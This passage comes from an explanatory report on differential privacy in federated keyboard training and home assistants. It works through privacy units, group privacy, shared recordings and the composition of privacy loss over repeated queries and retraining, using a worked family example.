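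Xu and colleagues checked this on several keyboard models by comparing rounds of 500 phones and a noise multiplier of 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 phones and a noise multiplier of 7. Divided by the number of phones, the noise is almost the same in both, about 0.0011 times the clip limit, and the models were about equally accurate. But the μ of a single round is 1.85 in the small version and 0.14 in the large one, so Google got more privacy by using thirteen times as many phones.

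The number of available phones limits the benefit of larger rounds, because larger rounds use up fresh phones sooner and shorten the gap between each phone's contributions. A model adapted to a single home gets no such benefit because it has only that home to learn from.

### Google's 2026 keyboard system

In all of these deployments, users had to trust Google's servers to add the noise. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a replacement that lets outsiders check that the noise is added. It relies on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a server's processor. The server's operator cannot read their memory, and they can produce a signed proof, called an attestation, of exactly which software they are running. AMD and Intel supply the hardware.

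In the new system, training happens off the phone. The phone encrypts its training examples and uploads them with a policy that contains the full training program and digital fingerprints of the software allowed to run it. Before uploading, the phone checks that the policy appears in a public log. A key service, which itself runs in protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to a machine that proves it is running the listed program. The keys expire after a set time, such as 30 days. Anyone can read the program in the log and confirm that it clips and adds noise before it releases a model.

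If a program crashed and repeated a round with fresh noise, Google could average the two results to remove some of the noise. To prevent this, the key service records the last released result and blocks the program from restarting from any earlier point.

Under the old arrangement, the examples stayed on the phone and only updates left it. Under the new one, the phone sends out the examples themselves in encrypted form, so a household has to trust the protected hardware that handles them. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current protected hardware has known security limitations. An attacker who broke it would get what people typed, and the noise in the finished model would not prevent that.

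The new system has all the uploads before training starts, so it can use each one equally often and space those uses as far apart as possible. For an English model after 5,000 rounds, the old system had let one phone take part up to eight times, with gaps as short as 561 rounds. The new one, with 11.8 million uploads, needed at most three participations, at least 1,822 rounds apart. To reach ρ = 0.232, the old schedule would have required a noise multiplier of 9.54, and the new one required 5.16.

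The new system also reaches more people. For a Japanese model, the old system trained for 38 days and used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. It was more likely to use phones that were available often or at unpopular hours. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

Google then tested English models on live keyboards, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. The best new model had ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model. Daly and colleagues adjusted the production figure to assume the same noise method. Typing speed and the share of words that people corrected stayed about the same, and training took three weeks instead of two months.

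At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the conversion formula from the previous section converts these values of ρ to an ε of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old. The exact formula for Gaussian noise gives 4.1 and 7.5. Matrix factorisation amounts to one large Gaussian mechanism, so μ = √(2ρ), which is 0.66 for the new model and 1.13 for the old. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best possible membership inference attack catches about 4.7% of the devices whose data Google used for the new model and about 12% for the old, while random guessing would catch 1%. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) describes μ = 1 as reasonably good protection; the new model is below that value and the old one slightly above it.

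Google can still see which encrypted uploads go into each round, so its privacy guarantee can't rely on amplification by sampling. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding that information, which could lower the provable ρ without adding noise.

### Apple's noisy votes

Apple has mostly used local noise. Its *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes a system that finds popular emojis and the most used health data types among hundreds of millions of users. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, from the time of iOS 11, gives an ε of 4 for keyboard suggestions and for Lookup Hints, with at most two reports a day per user. These budgets add up, and *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) found that an earlier version allowed a total ε of up to 16, renewed daily.

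Apple's ε of 4 and Google's ε of 4.7 can't be compared directly, even though a lower ε normally means stronger privacy. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Apple's ε allows an attacker a true-positive rate of up to 55% on a single report, compared with 4.7% for Google's model. However, Apple's noise limits what Apple itself can learn, while Google relies on protected hardware to keep the raw data from itself.

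MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (April 2025) describes how Apple now also uses device reports to choose training data for its language models. A language model writes a large set of synthetic emails without seeing any real ones, such as Apple's example, "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?" Apple converts each email into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to some devices whose owners have opted into Device Analytics. Each device compares them with a few recent emails and picks the closest match. Apple collects these choices as noisy votes and learns which synthetic emails are chosen most often, but not which one any device chose. It can then write variations on the most popular emails, such as replacing tennis with soccer, and hold another vote.

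This avoids the main difficulty of DP-SGD. Only the votes depend on people's emails, so training on the winning texts is post-processing and uses no more of the privacy budget, however large the model or long the training. The model also learns less. It learns which kinds of email are common, but it cannot learn a phrase from people's emails unless a synthetic email contains it.

Apple uses a similar poll for Genmoji, its custom emoji generator. Devices report, with noise, whether they have seen a given fragment of a prompt, and hundreds of people have to use the same term before Apple can discover it. Neither the post nor Apple's privacy notice of 14 September 2026 gives an ε for either system.

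### Speech, wake words and home assistants

For a smart speaker, the nearest equivalent to a keyboard model is the wake-word detector, the small model that listens for a phrase such as "Hey Siri". *Federated Learning for Keyword Spotting* (2018) investigated training one across devices so that recordings would not have to leave them. *Training Keyword Spotting Models on Non-IID Data with Federated Learning* (2020) reports error rates comparable to those of central training. It also gives a practical reason to train on the device, which is that companies do not log when a detector wakes by mistake, so central training has to use substitute data.

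Federated learning alone provides no ε, however, and the 2020 paper says that differential privacy can be combined with it. *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2025) still describes federated training of wake-word models as an approach researchers are exploring, and its working example is Google's keyboard. Daly and colleagues mention that Apple's federated system led to models for personalised speech recognition in Siri, but they give no privacy budget for those models.

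The closest thing to a budget for a home assistant's model comes from Apple's research. In *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition*, Pelikan, Azam and colleagues (2023) trained a speech recogniser with about 250 million parameters, treating each speaker in a public dataset as one user. At first the noise was too large for the model to learn well, because gradients in some layers are about ten times smaller than in others. Clipping each layer's gradients separately, with the same noise, reduced the share of words the model got wrong from 31.1% to 20.4%, compared with 19.1% without noise.

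With only 34,753 speakers in the dataset, the noise gave an ε of about 120 million, which is no protection. Pelikan and colleagues calculated that with about 70 million users and 200,000 in each round, ε would be 7.2 at δ = 10⁻⁹. With about 7 million users and more noise, ε would be 4.5 and the error rate 23.7%. These budgets are extrapolations that assume the error rate would stay the same at the larger scale and the server could sample users at random, though Pelikan and colleagues expect that DP-FTRL would need only a moderately larger population.

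Google has published a privacy budget for statistics about transcripts, but not for a model trained on them. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, announced a system for studying how people use generative AI features on their devices. According to slides published by USENIX, a language model running in protected hardware labels transcripts with topics such as "reminder" or "business meeting", and analysts receive only noisy counts. The slides give an ε of 1 per user for discovering the labels. Topics that hardly anyone mentions, such as an alien encounter, stay hidden.

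No maker of a home assistant appears to have published an ε for the assistant's own speech, wake-word or language models. Google and Apple both sell assistants, but the budgets they have published are for other products. The makers' documents that Zhang and colleagues compared also suggest that no such figure has been published, though one could still exist in technical documentation that few people have read.

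The keyboard results also would not carry over easily to the language model behind a modern assistant. Google's new system has so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters, while the model in HomeLLaMA has 8 billion.

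## Does the guarantee protect a recording, a device, a resident or a household?

The privacy budgets for Google's keyboard each cover one device, but a home has at least four possible units of privacy: a recording, a device, a resident and the whole household. An ε that applies to one of the grandmother's recordings gives her far less protection than the same ε applied to her household.

### The same ε for four units

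Suppose the assistant's maker counts the requests to turn on a light that all its customers made between two and four in the morning last month, adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1, and publishes the result. The family made 30 of these requests.

| Resident | Hallway | Kitchen | Living room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 18 | 4 | 0 | 22 |
| Father | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Teenager | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
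| Whole household | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 |

Removing one recording changes the count by 1, so ε is 1 for a recording. Removing the hallway device's data changes it by 20, the grandmother's by 22 and the household's by 30, so ε is at least 20, 22 and 30 for these units. An observer who was undecided about whether a single request happened could become at most 73% sure that it did. But the noise exceeds 5 less than 1% of the time, so an observer who knew about all the other requests could almost certainly tell whether the grandmother had a month of bad nights.

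To give every household an ε of 1, the maker could count at most 30 requests from each and raise the noise scale to 30. The added noise would be too small to notice in a national total of several million requests.

At the same ε, a household guarantee is at least as strong as the other three, because a household's data include those of its devices and residents. We can't rank device and resident guarantees this way, because a device's data and a resident's data can overlap without either containing the other. For example, the hallway device's data include two of the father's requests but don't include four of the grandmother's.

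The unit can also be smaller than a recording. DP-SGD applies its clip limit to each training example, so the guarantee covers whatever the developer treats as one example. If a developer cuts a ten-minute dinner conversation into twenty half-minute examples, an "example-level" guarantee covers half a minute of it. Ponomareva and colleagues note that splitting articles into paragraphs likewise makes the paragraph the unit. They consider example-level guarantees of limited meaning in most real applications and recommend protecting users or larger groups. Some units are also limited in time. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes an older system whose local guarantee was an ε of 10 "per device, per day".

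A company can make promises for several units at once. *Hybrid-PDP* (Ding, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives every record and every user a separate ε. Suppose the grandmother's total is 2 and her four recordings have limits of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, with the lowest on the most sensitive one. The method picks a threshold, say 0.5, deletes recordings with a lower limit and treats the rest as if their limit were 0.5. The remaining three add up to 1.5, within her total of 2. For counts, sums and maxima, the median error was 6.6 times smaller than that of the best alternative. The method protects the most sensitive recordings by leaving them out, so the statistics may miss the nights that matter most to her. It also assumes each record belongs to one person, which is often false in a home.

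### What Google's device-level guarantee covers

Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) explains that the guarantee for the first Spanish keyboard model covers all the data on each device, not just individual training examples. Xu and Zhang call the later keyboard guarantees "user-level", which is accurate only for someone with one phone.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), who trained keyboard models for India and the United States, state most carefully what the guarantee protects in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*. They define neighbouring datasets as differing in all the data stored on one device. They note that the guarantee is the same as a user-level one for a person with a single device. It is stronger when several people share a device, because it hides all of them together, and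 weaker when one person has several devices that all take part in training.

Most people type on one phone that nobody else uses, so for a keyboard, protecting the device is a reasonable substitute for protecting the user. With home assistants, several people may share a device and one person may use several devices. The hallway device is shared, so its guarantee covers the father's requests there as well as the grandmother's. But she also talks to the kitchen device, and hiding the data from one device still leaves traces of her requests to the other.

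Accounts are an imperfect unit too. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that some people have several accounts and others share one, and that datasets almost never have the labels needed for a true person-level guarantee.

### Group privacy

A guarantee for one unit implies a weaker one for several units together, called group privacy. To derive it for two devices, let D₀ be the full dataset, D₁ the dataset without the hallway device and D₂ the dataset without the hallway and kitchen devices. Each step removes one device, so the definition applies twice:

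Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ

≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ) + δ

= e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

Repeating the step gives the rule for k units.

| Guarantee for one unit | Guarantee for k units |
|---|---|
| ε (with δ = 0) | kε |
| (ε, δ) | kε, with δ multiplied by 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε) |
| ρ | k²ρ |
| μ | kμ |

The last two rows are easiest to see with Gaussian noise. If one device can move the result by up to Δ, k devices can move it by up to kΔ. This multiplies μ = Δ/σ by k and ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) by k².

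Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, it is easy to overlook that δ grows faster than the size of the group. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest protecting groups of b records by training with ε/b and δ/b. But for a group of three and a total ε of 3, the formula in the table gives a δ 3.7 times as large as intended.

### Three devices in one home

There is no published budget for a home assistant's own models, so this example uses the one Daly and colleagues report for Google's latest keyboard model, ρ = 0.215 per device. Suppose the family's three assistant devices all took part in training a model under that budget. If the parents' phones also ran the assistant, there would be five devices.

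| Devices | μ | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.215 | 4.7 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 1.97 | 1.94 | 15 | 36% |
| 5 | 3.28 | 5.38 | 28 | 83% |

A guarantee that is respectable for one device is weak for a home with three and almost none for a home with five. The values of ε come from the conversion formula for ρ. The exact formula for Gaussian noise lowers them only to 14 for three devices and 26 for five.

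Someone who knew only the pair (4.7, 10⁻¹⁰) would get a weaker bound. For three devices, the second rule in the table gives an ε of 14, but δ grows about 11,000-fold, to roughly one in a million. For five devices, δ reaches 1.3%, far too large to be useful. This is another reason for companies to publish ρ or μ.

The 36% and 83% are upper limits. They assume a fully informed attacker and the worst possible timing, in which the home's devices join the same rounds and push the model's parameters in the same direction. If the three devices instead joined rounds so far apart that their traces didn't overlap, μ would grow by a factor of √3 rather than 3, to 1.14, and the highest true-positive rate would be 12%. But treating each device as a separate unit doesn't require spacing out devices from the same home, so the household can't count on this.

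### Protecting the household directly

The maker could design the guarantee to protect the household from the start. It would combine the updates from all devices on one account, clip the combined update once, and leave a long gap between the training rounds that include that account.

If every home had three devices, there would be a third as many households as devices, and each household would have to take part about three times as often as a device does now to fill the same rounds. As long as the traces still didn't overlap, this would multiply μ by √3, so the maker would need about 1.7 times as much noise to give each household the protection that each device has now. Using group privacy to provide the same protection would require three times as much noise.

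Larger units are harder to protect when there are few of them. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that privately fine-tuning a large language model typically takes at least tens of thousands of units, which is a problem for a project meant to protect whole hospitals. A large maker of home assistants has millions of customers, so protecting whole households seems feasible for pooled models.

### Recordings that belong to several people

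When the mother asks the assistant to remind the grandmother about her heart tablets, the recording contains the mother's voice and information about the grandmother's illness. A guarantee that assigns the recording only to its speaker protects it as the mother's data.

*It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem using emails, in which a sender may mention a recipient's surgery. In its multi-attribution model, a record can belong to several people. The model represents this as a hypergraph, a network in which each person is a point and each record is a hyperedge, a link joining all the people it belongs to, however many there are.

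They work with fixed-graph privacy. Two datasets are neighbours if they have the same links and differ only in the contents of records that belong to one person, all of which may change completely. Even if every recording that involved the grandmother mentioned her heart, training would produce any given model with about the same probability as if those recordings had all been about the weather.

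Node privacy is stronger than fixed-graph privacy. Its neighbouring datasets differ by one person and all the records that belong to them, so it also hides how many records there were and who shared them. The secret in an email is usually its text, but in a home the links between people and records can be revealing too. For example, the number of requests involving the grandmother might double after a fall, and fixed-graph privacy does not formally cover that number.

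### Choosing which recordings to use

To give each person a guarantee, the maker has to limit how many training records involve that person, which is called contribution bounding. If every record has one owner, the maker can pick up to k records per person. When records are shared, each one counts toward several people's limits. Finding the largest set that stays within everyone's limit is NP-hard, so no known method finds it quickly for every large dataset.

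Ganesh and colleagues use a greedy rule instead. It sorts the records by number of people, fewest first, then goes through them once and keeps each record unless someone in it already appears in k kept records. Here is the rule with k = 2 on six recordings from the family, which are already in order.

| Recording | People it belongs to | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grandmother asks for the hallway light | Grandmother | Yes |
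| 2. Mother sets a kitchen timer | Mother | Yes |
| 3. Mother sets a reminder for the grandmother's heart tablets | Mother, grandmother | Yes |
| 4. Mother asks when the teenager got home | Mother, teenager | No, the mother has two |
| 5. Father books the teenager a driving lesson | Father, teenager | Yes |
| 6. Father adds the grandmother's heart scan to the mother's calendar | Father, mother, grandmother | No, the mother and grandmother have two |

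The rule keeps four of the six recordings. This is the maximum, because the mother appears in four and only two of those can be kept. If recording 4 had come before recording 3, the rule would have kept the question about the teenager and dropped the recording about the heart tablets.

If the maker had attributed recordings only to the people who speak in them, it could have kept recordings 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. The grandmother would then be in three recordings despite the limit of two, and no limit would apply to the teenager, who never speaks in these recordings.

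Group privacy turns the limit on each resident into a guarantee, but a much weaker one for the household. If the noise gives each recording μ = 0.5 over the whole of training, a resident with two recordings has μ = 1, and the household, with four recordings in all, has μ = 2.

The example also shows why this procedure doesn't satisfy node privacy. If the grandmother and her three recordings are removed, the mother has room for recording 4, so the question about the teenager enters the training set. Removing one person changes which of the other people's recordings the maker uses, and in a large network such changes can spread. Ganesh and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to matter in practice, because the maker selects recordings without looking at their contents and trains the model without using the links. A violation would have to come from a correlation between the contents and the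 links. Ganesh and colleagues know of only extremely brittle counterexamples, but they leave open whether a realistic attack exists.

### What the experiments found

Ganesh and colleagues tested the greedy rule on 1.9 million abstracts of research papers, treating each abstract as belonging to all of its authors. They used the selected abstracts to fine-tune a small language model to fill in missing words. With a limit of two abstracts per author, the rule kept 370,019 abstracts and an exact solver kept 374,663. With a limit of three, the rule kept 475,831 and the solver 482,128. The rule therefore kept about 99% of the maximum in both cases. The solver did not finish for higher limits.

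The greedy rule's preference for records with few people did more harm. The researchers compared the rule's selection with a random one of the same size, using the same noise for both even though the random selection broke the limits. The rule's selection gave a worse model, with a loss equivalent to dividing ε by about √2 or more. Abstracts with many authors made better training data, and the rule tended to drop them.

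Correcting the imbalance still did not help with the abstracts, because the corrected selections were smaller and needed more noise. Reusing some abstracts to fill the authors' limits helped for the same reason. On artificial data, a balanced selection sometimes did better. The ε values for the abstracts are partly hypothetical, because the researchers calculated them for larger batches than they trained on. This is a common shortcut in research.

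In a smart home, the same preference would favour requests that people make alone, such as the grandmother's at three in the morning, over family conversations. It would also favour people who live alone. A speech recogniser trained on the selected recordings might make more mistakes at a crowded dinner table.

Later work makes the selection faster and the training more accurate. The greedy rule handles records one at a time, which is slow for very large datasets. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) describes a parallel algorithm. In each round, software acting for each person proposes as many records as that person's limit still allows, following a shared random order, and the system keeps a record only if all its owners have proposed it. If the shared order is the order in the table, the grandmother proposes recordings 1 and 3,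 the mother 2 and 3, the father 5 and 6, and the teenager 4 and 5. Only recordings 1, 2, 3 and 5 have been proposed by all their owners, so one round gives the same result as the greedy rule. Limits can differ between people, so the grandmother's could be stricter than the others'. The paper reports no experiments.

Dong and Ganesh found a way to combine correlated noise with random sampling when a record can involve several people. Each round draws records at random and skips any record that shares a person with one drawn in the last few rounds. If a round drew the reminder about the heart tablets, the next few rounds would skip every recording that involves the mother or the grandmother, which is every recording in the table except the driving lesson. In a test on abstracts with at least two authors and a limit of two abstracts per author, the method did better than DP-SGD at every ε tested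 from 2 upwards, but worse at an ε of 1.

### When the device does not know whose data it has

All of these methods need a list of the people in each record. Ganesh and colleagues assume the list is readily available, as it is for an email with a sender and recipients. They acknowledge that it can be difficult to get for photographs, where software would first have to identify the faces. In that case they suggest either adding assumptions, such as a cap on how many records one person appears in, or going back to one owner per record.

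Databases can supply some of the links. *DP4SQL* (2026) works out who owns a record from the references between tables. In a university database, an enrolment refers to a student and a course section, and the section refers to a lecturer, so the enrolment belongs to both student and lecturer. A device maker's table of recordings might similarly refer to a device and an account. But the account may be in the father's name, and the table probably has no column showing that "she" in a recording means the grandmother.

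A home device would have to work out who was speaking, who else was audible and whom they were talking about. Voice recognition helps identify the speaker, but it makes mistakes that weaken the guarantee without anyone noticing. Suppose the limit is two recordings per person, with μ = 0.5 for each, and the software files three more of the grandmother's recordings under other residents' names. She is then in five training recordings, her μ is 2.5 instead of 1, and the highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives rises from 9% to 57%.

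The list is also sensitive. To protect the grandmother as an individual, the maker would have to keep a record of every time she spoke or somebody mentioned her. Fixed-graph privacy treats this information as public for the proof, but Ganesh and colleagues note that it should stay confidential in practice.

Making the household the unit avoids most of this. The maker needs to know only which home a recording came from, and the guarantee covers everyone in that home's recordings, including guests, whether or not the device recognised them. A friend who stays for breakfast has no account or voice profile, and may not know that the kitchen device is listening. A system that sets limits only for listed residents would not limit how many recordings of the friend go into training.

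A household's guarantee is weaker for a secret that people in several homes repeat. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of relatives who each discuss one family member's medical condition. If the parents both mention the grandmother's heart at home, their household's guarantee covers everything they say about it. If an aunt also asks her own assistant about it, the secret is in the data of two households, which are separate units. With μ = 0.66 for each household, the highest true-positive rate the guarantee allows an observer at 1% false positives then rises from 4.7% to 16%. These figures count only what people said, and an observer may also guess one relative's condition from another's behaviour. An ideal guarantee might make the secret itself the unit, but Ponomareva and colleagues consider that unrealistic for now, because software would have to recognise what is secret and where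 it begins and ends.

The same arithmetic applies to people who regularly spend time in other people's homes. If a carer visits the grandmother and four other clients, and the assistants in all five homes contribute recordings of the carer's voice, she has the protection of a group of five households. The best possible attack could detect her up to 83% of the time, although the limit for each household is 4.7%.

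## What happens to the budget when the assistant is queried and retrained for years?

A family may keep a home assistant for ten years. In that time, its maker will answer many questions about how people use it and train many versions of its models. The family's privacy loss grows only if the maker goes back to their data.

Querying a finished model uses no more of the privacy budget. If the maker trained a speech recogniser once with differential privacy, customers can send it a billion requests and ε stays the same, because answering them is post-processing.

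Each answer computed from the homes' own reports needs fresh noise and adds to the privacy loss. If analysts ask every morning how many homes had someone awake at three, the loss grows every day. Retraining also adds to it. The maker can start from the previous private model without adding to the loss, but the new gradients are computed from household data, so every new version counts as another release.

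### Asking the same question 100 times

Suppose the maker counts the homes that were awake at three last night and adds Laplace noise with ε = 0.1. The noise has a standard deviation of 14 homes, so one answer reveals almost nothing about the grandmother. But if an analyst asks 100 times, with fresh noise each time, and averages the answers, the errors partly cancel and the standard deviation falls to 1.4 homes. The total ε is then 100 × 0.1 = 10.

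This also works when the questions aren't identical. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer who sees how many staff are being treated for cancer. If the count is exact and goes up on the day one employee takes off for a medical appointment, the employer can guess that the employee is being treated for cancer. An exact count of wakeful homes, published before and after the family connects its first device, would expose the family in the same way. Adding independent noise to both counts hides the difference, but each count uses some of the family's privacy budget.

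### Adding up the losses

Under the simplest rule, basic composition, the ε values add up. If the noise in each release is independent, the probability of a series of outputs is the product of their separate probabilities. Changing one home's data multiplies each probability by at most e^ε, so it multiplies the product of k of them by at most e^(kε). *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) notes that no smaller total holds for every mechanism.

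This total is exact but pessimistic. Basic composition gives the analyst's 100 answers a total ε of 10, although a single answer at ε = 1 would have been as accurate as their average. Steinke explains that the difference arises because pure ε must cover the worst case, however unlikely. With Laplace noise, the privacy loss reaches its maximum only if all 100 noise values are positive, which has a 1 in 2^100 chance of happening.

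Allowing a small δ removes it. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) states the rule known as advanced composition. For k releases, each with the same ε and no δ of its own, the total is

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

When ε is small, the first term dominates initially. It grows with the square root of k, so quadrupling the number of releases only doubles it. The second term grows in proportion to k, so it eventually becomes as large as the first.

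The third method converts each release's guarantee to ρ and adds the results. Bun and Steinke show that a pure guarantee of ε implies ρ = ε²/2, and that the ρ values of successive releases add up. The table applies all three methods to a report that the maker publishes every day at ε = 0.1, using δ = 10⁻⁶ for the second and third.

| Rule | Total ε after one year | Total ε after five years |
|---|---|---|
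| Basic composition | 36.5 | 182.5 |
| Advanced composition | 13.9 | 41.6 |
| Adding ρ | 11.9 | 31.6 |

In the third row, ρ for one year is 365 × 0.005 = 1.825, so ε is 1.825 + 2√(1.825 × 13.8) = 11.9. *The Influence of Differential Privacy on Short Term Electric Load Forecasting* (Eibl, Grassal and colleagues, 2018) uses a sharper version of advanced composition for repeated meter readings, and that version also gives 11.9 here.

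As with DP-SGD, better accounting lowers the reported ε without changing the noise. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) compared the rules for a much smaller ε and found that advanced composition overstated the best possible total by 30% to 40%. For a year of daily reports, the best possible total is a little over 10. Bun and Steinke point out that calculating that total exactly is computationally very hard when the releases have different budgets. This is another reason engineers prefer to add ρ.

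### Retraining every quarter

Google's latest keyboard model had ρ = 0.215 per device. Daly and colleagues don't say how often it is replaced, but suppose a maker trained an assistant's model with the same ρ every quarter, and the hallway device contributed data every time.

| Time | Models released | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1 | 0.215 | 4.7 | 4.7% |
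| One year | 4 | 0.86 | 9.8 | 16% |
| Two years | 8 | 1.72 | 14 | 32% |
| Five years | 20 | 4.3 | 24 | 73% |

The last column is for an observer who has kept every version and wants to know whether the hallway device contributed. Withdrawing an old model doesn't lower the total, since someone may have copied it.

To keep the five-year total at 0.215, the maker would need about 4.5 (√20) times as much noise in each model. It could instead rotate the devices so that each contributes to only one model in four. Each device's total after five years would then be ρ = 1.075, and the highest true-positive rate would be 19%. Each model would learn from only a quarter of the devices, but that would probably be enough for a maker with tens of millions of customers.

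These figures are for one device. If a home has three devices that all contribute every time, group privacy multiplies ρ by nine, to 38.7 after five years, and at that level the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

Failed attempts also use up the budget. If the maker trains five versions on the same data and looks at all of them before choosing one, it has made five releases. Daly and colleagues tested only one configuration for each model. They suggest that the training program could search for good settings inside the protected hardware, so that the operator wouldn't have to run several jobs. The program would still have to count the search against the budget, because people's data would affect which settings it chose.

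### One night, one week or the whole routine

A guarantee for data that arrive over time must specify how much of the stream it hides. Under event-level privacy, neighbouring datasets differ in a single event, such as one home's answer for one night. Under w-event privacy, they can differ in all the events within a single window of w consecutive time steps. Under user-level privacy, they can differ in the protected unit's whole history. *Enhancing Smart Home Privacy*, a tutorial that uses smart thermostats as an example, explains how to apply event-level and w-event methods on the device.

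The same daily report at ε = 0.1 satisfies all of these, but with very different values. The privacy unit is one home, and the totals use basic composition.

| Guarantee | What it hides | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Event-level | Any one night | 0.1 |
| w-event, w = 7 | Any seven nights in a row | 0.7 |
| w-event, w = 30 | Any thirty nights in a row | 3 |
| User-level, one year | All 365 nights | 36.5 |

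An event-level ε of 0.1 gives excellent protection to a secret that concerns a single evening. If the parents had a loud argument one night in March, an attack on the reports with a false-positive rate of 1% would detect it at most 1.1% of the time.

The grandmother's insomnia is a habit, so it affects many reports. The noise hides whether she was up on any single night, but someone who knows the other homes' answers can combine all the reports to try to work out whether she is up every night or never. Her habit shifts every report slightly in the same direction, while the noise pushes some up and others down. With a year of reports, the best attack at the same false-positive rate succeeds about a third of the time. With five years, it succeeds about 97% of the time.

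A w-event guarantee helps with secrets that last a limited time, such as a week's holiday or a visitor who stays for a fortnight, but a chronic illness outlasts any window that a maker is likely to choose. The system can also save some of its budget by using a little of it to check whether the count has changed much, and republishing the old figure if it hasn't.

Most published guarantees for repeated statistics cover short periods. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, kept by a privacy researcher who writes as Ted, gives the unit that each system's guarantee covers. Google's Covid-19 mobility reports had a daily ε of 2.64 per user, and Facebook's had a daily ε of 2 per user. Some systems also reuse old data. One of LinkedIn's monthly reports on job skills covers the previous five years, so an unchanged entry is used in 60 reports and its total ε reaches 6.

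### Publishing a running total

A company may want a running total, such as the number of wakeful nights across all homes since January. This problem is called continual counting. The company can add up the noisy daily counts, but the noise adds up too. After 365 days, the standard deviation of the total's noise is √365, or about 19, times that of one day's noise.

The blocks that Google's DP-FTRL uses for training also solve this problem. Over a year, with blocks of up to 256 days, each night falls into at most nine blocks and a running total needs at most eight. The Gaussian noise in the total is therefore at most √9 × √8 ≈ 8.5 times that of one day, compared with 19 times without the blocks. After five years, it is at most 10.5 times with the blocks and 43 times without them.

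That comparison holds the event-level guarantee fixed, but blocks are much worse than separate daily counts at hiding a routine. Suppose each night is protected at μ = 0.1, which requires noise with a standard deviation of 30 on each block. The total on day 365 combines six blocks, so its noise has a standard deviation of 30 × √6 = 73. If the grandmother was up every night, she has added 365 to the total, which is five times that standard deviation. An observer who knows about the other homes can be almost certain of her routine from that total alone. With separate noisy daily counts, her contribution to their sum would be only 1.9 times the standard deviation of the noise.

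This is expected, because a more accurate total also reflects her data more accurately. A company could truthfully report that it had halved the error at the same event-level ε, even though the change left the households with the most regular habits with less privacy.

### Reusing the noise

A company can stop the averaging attack by giving the same noisy answer each time a question is repeated, which researchers call memoisation. LinkedIn does this in a system that lets marketers ask about the people who engage with their posts. According to Ted's list, the noise comes from a seed, so asking the same question 100 times in one day returns the same answer each time and reveals no more than asking once.

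LinkedIn loads new data every day, and a differently worded question gets different noise, so the system also limits how many questions each analyst can ask. One answer has ε = 0.15, and the monthly limit allows each analyst a total of 34.9. A user's total would be higher if several analysts pooled their answers.

Devices can reuse noise too. Suppose the hallway device applies randomised response at ε = 1 but generates only two noisy answers, one for nights when somebody was up and one for nights when everyone slept, and repeats them for years. If the grandmother is up every night, the maker receives the same answer every night. Assuming it was undecided at the start, it never becomes more than 73% sure whether anyone was up.

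Memoisation can reveal when her life changes. Say she sleeps well until June and then becomes ill. If the two stored answers differ, as they do 61% of the time at ε = 1, the reports switch in June and stay switched. The maker can't be sure which answer means "awake", but it knows which night something changed in that home. Fresh noise on each report would have blurred the date, but it would have let the maker average the noise away. Memoisation therefore suits facts that rarely change, such as the language a family speaks, better than it suits sleep.

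### Stopping when the budget is spent

A privacy filter enforces a limit on total privacy loss. Before each release, the software adds that release's privacy loss to the running total, and it refuses the release if the result would exceed the limit. If the limit is ρ = 0.86 and each model uses 0.215, the filter refuses the fifth model. Nobody has to know in advance how many releases there will be, whereas the advanced composition formula assumes that k and ε are fixed from the start.

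Google's new training system contains a simple check of this sort. In the example Daly and colleagues publish, the training program stops with an error if its ρ would exceed 0.58. That limit is written into the program's public source code and applies only to that program. A new program for next quarter's model would have its own limit, and the design Daly and colleagues describe does not track the total privacy loss across successive models.

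When the privacy budget is used up, the maker can keep the last model in service without further privacy loss, but the model can't learn new slang or the names of new songs. The maker can also start a new budget, which is tempting and which companies do.

### Apple's daily budget

The best-documented case is Apple's. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) found that the software permitted a total ε of 16 a day. The researchers decompiled the code on a Mac, followed it as it ran, and changed the configuration files to see what happened. Each record that left the computer had an unremarkable ε of 1 or 2. The total reached 16 because a device could send 14 records a day: two new words at ε = 2 each, ten links into apps at 1 each, one emoji at 1 and one search record at 1.

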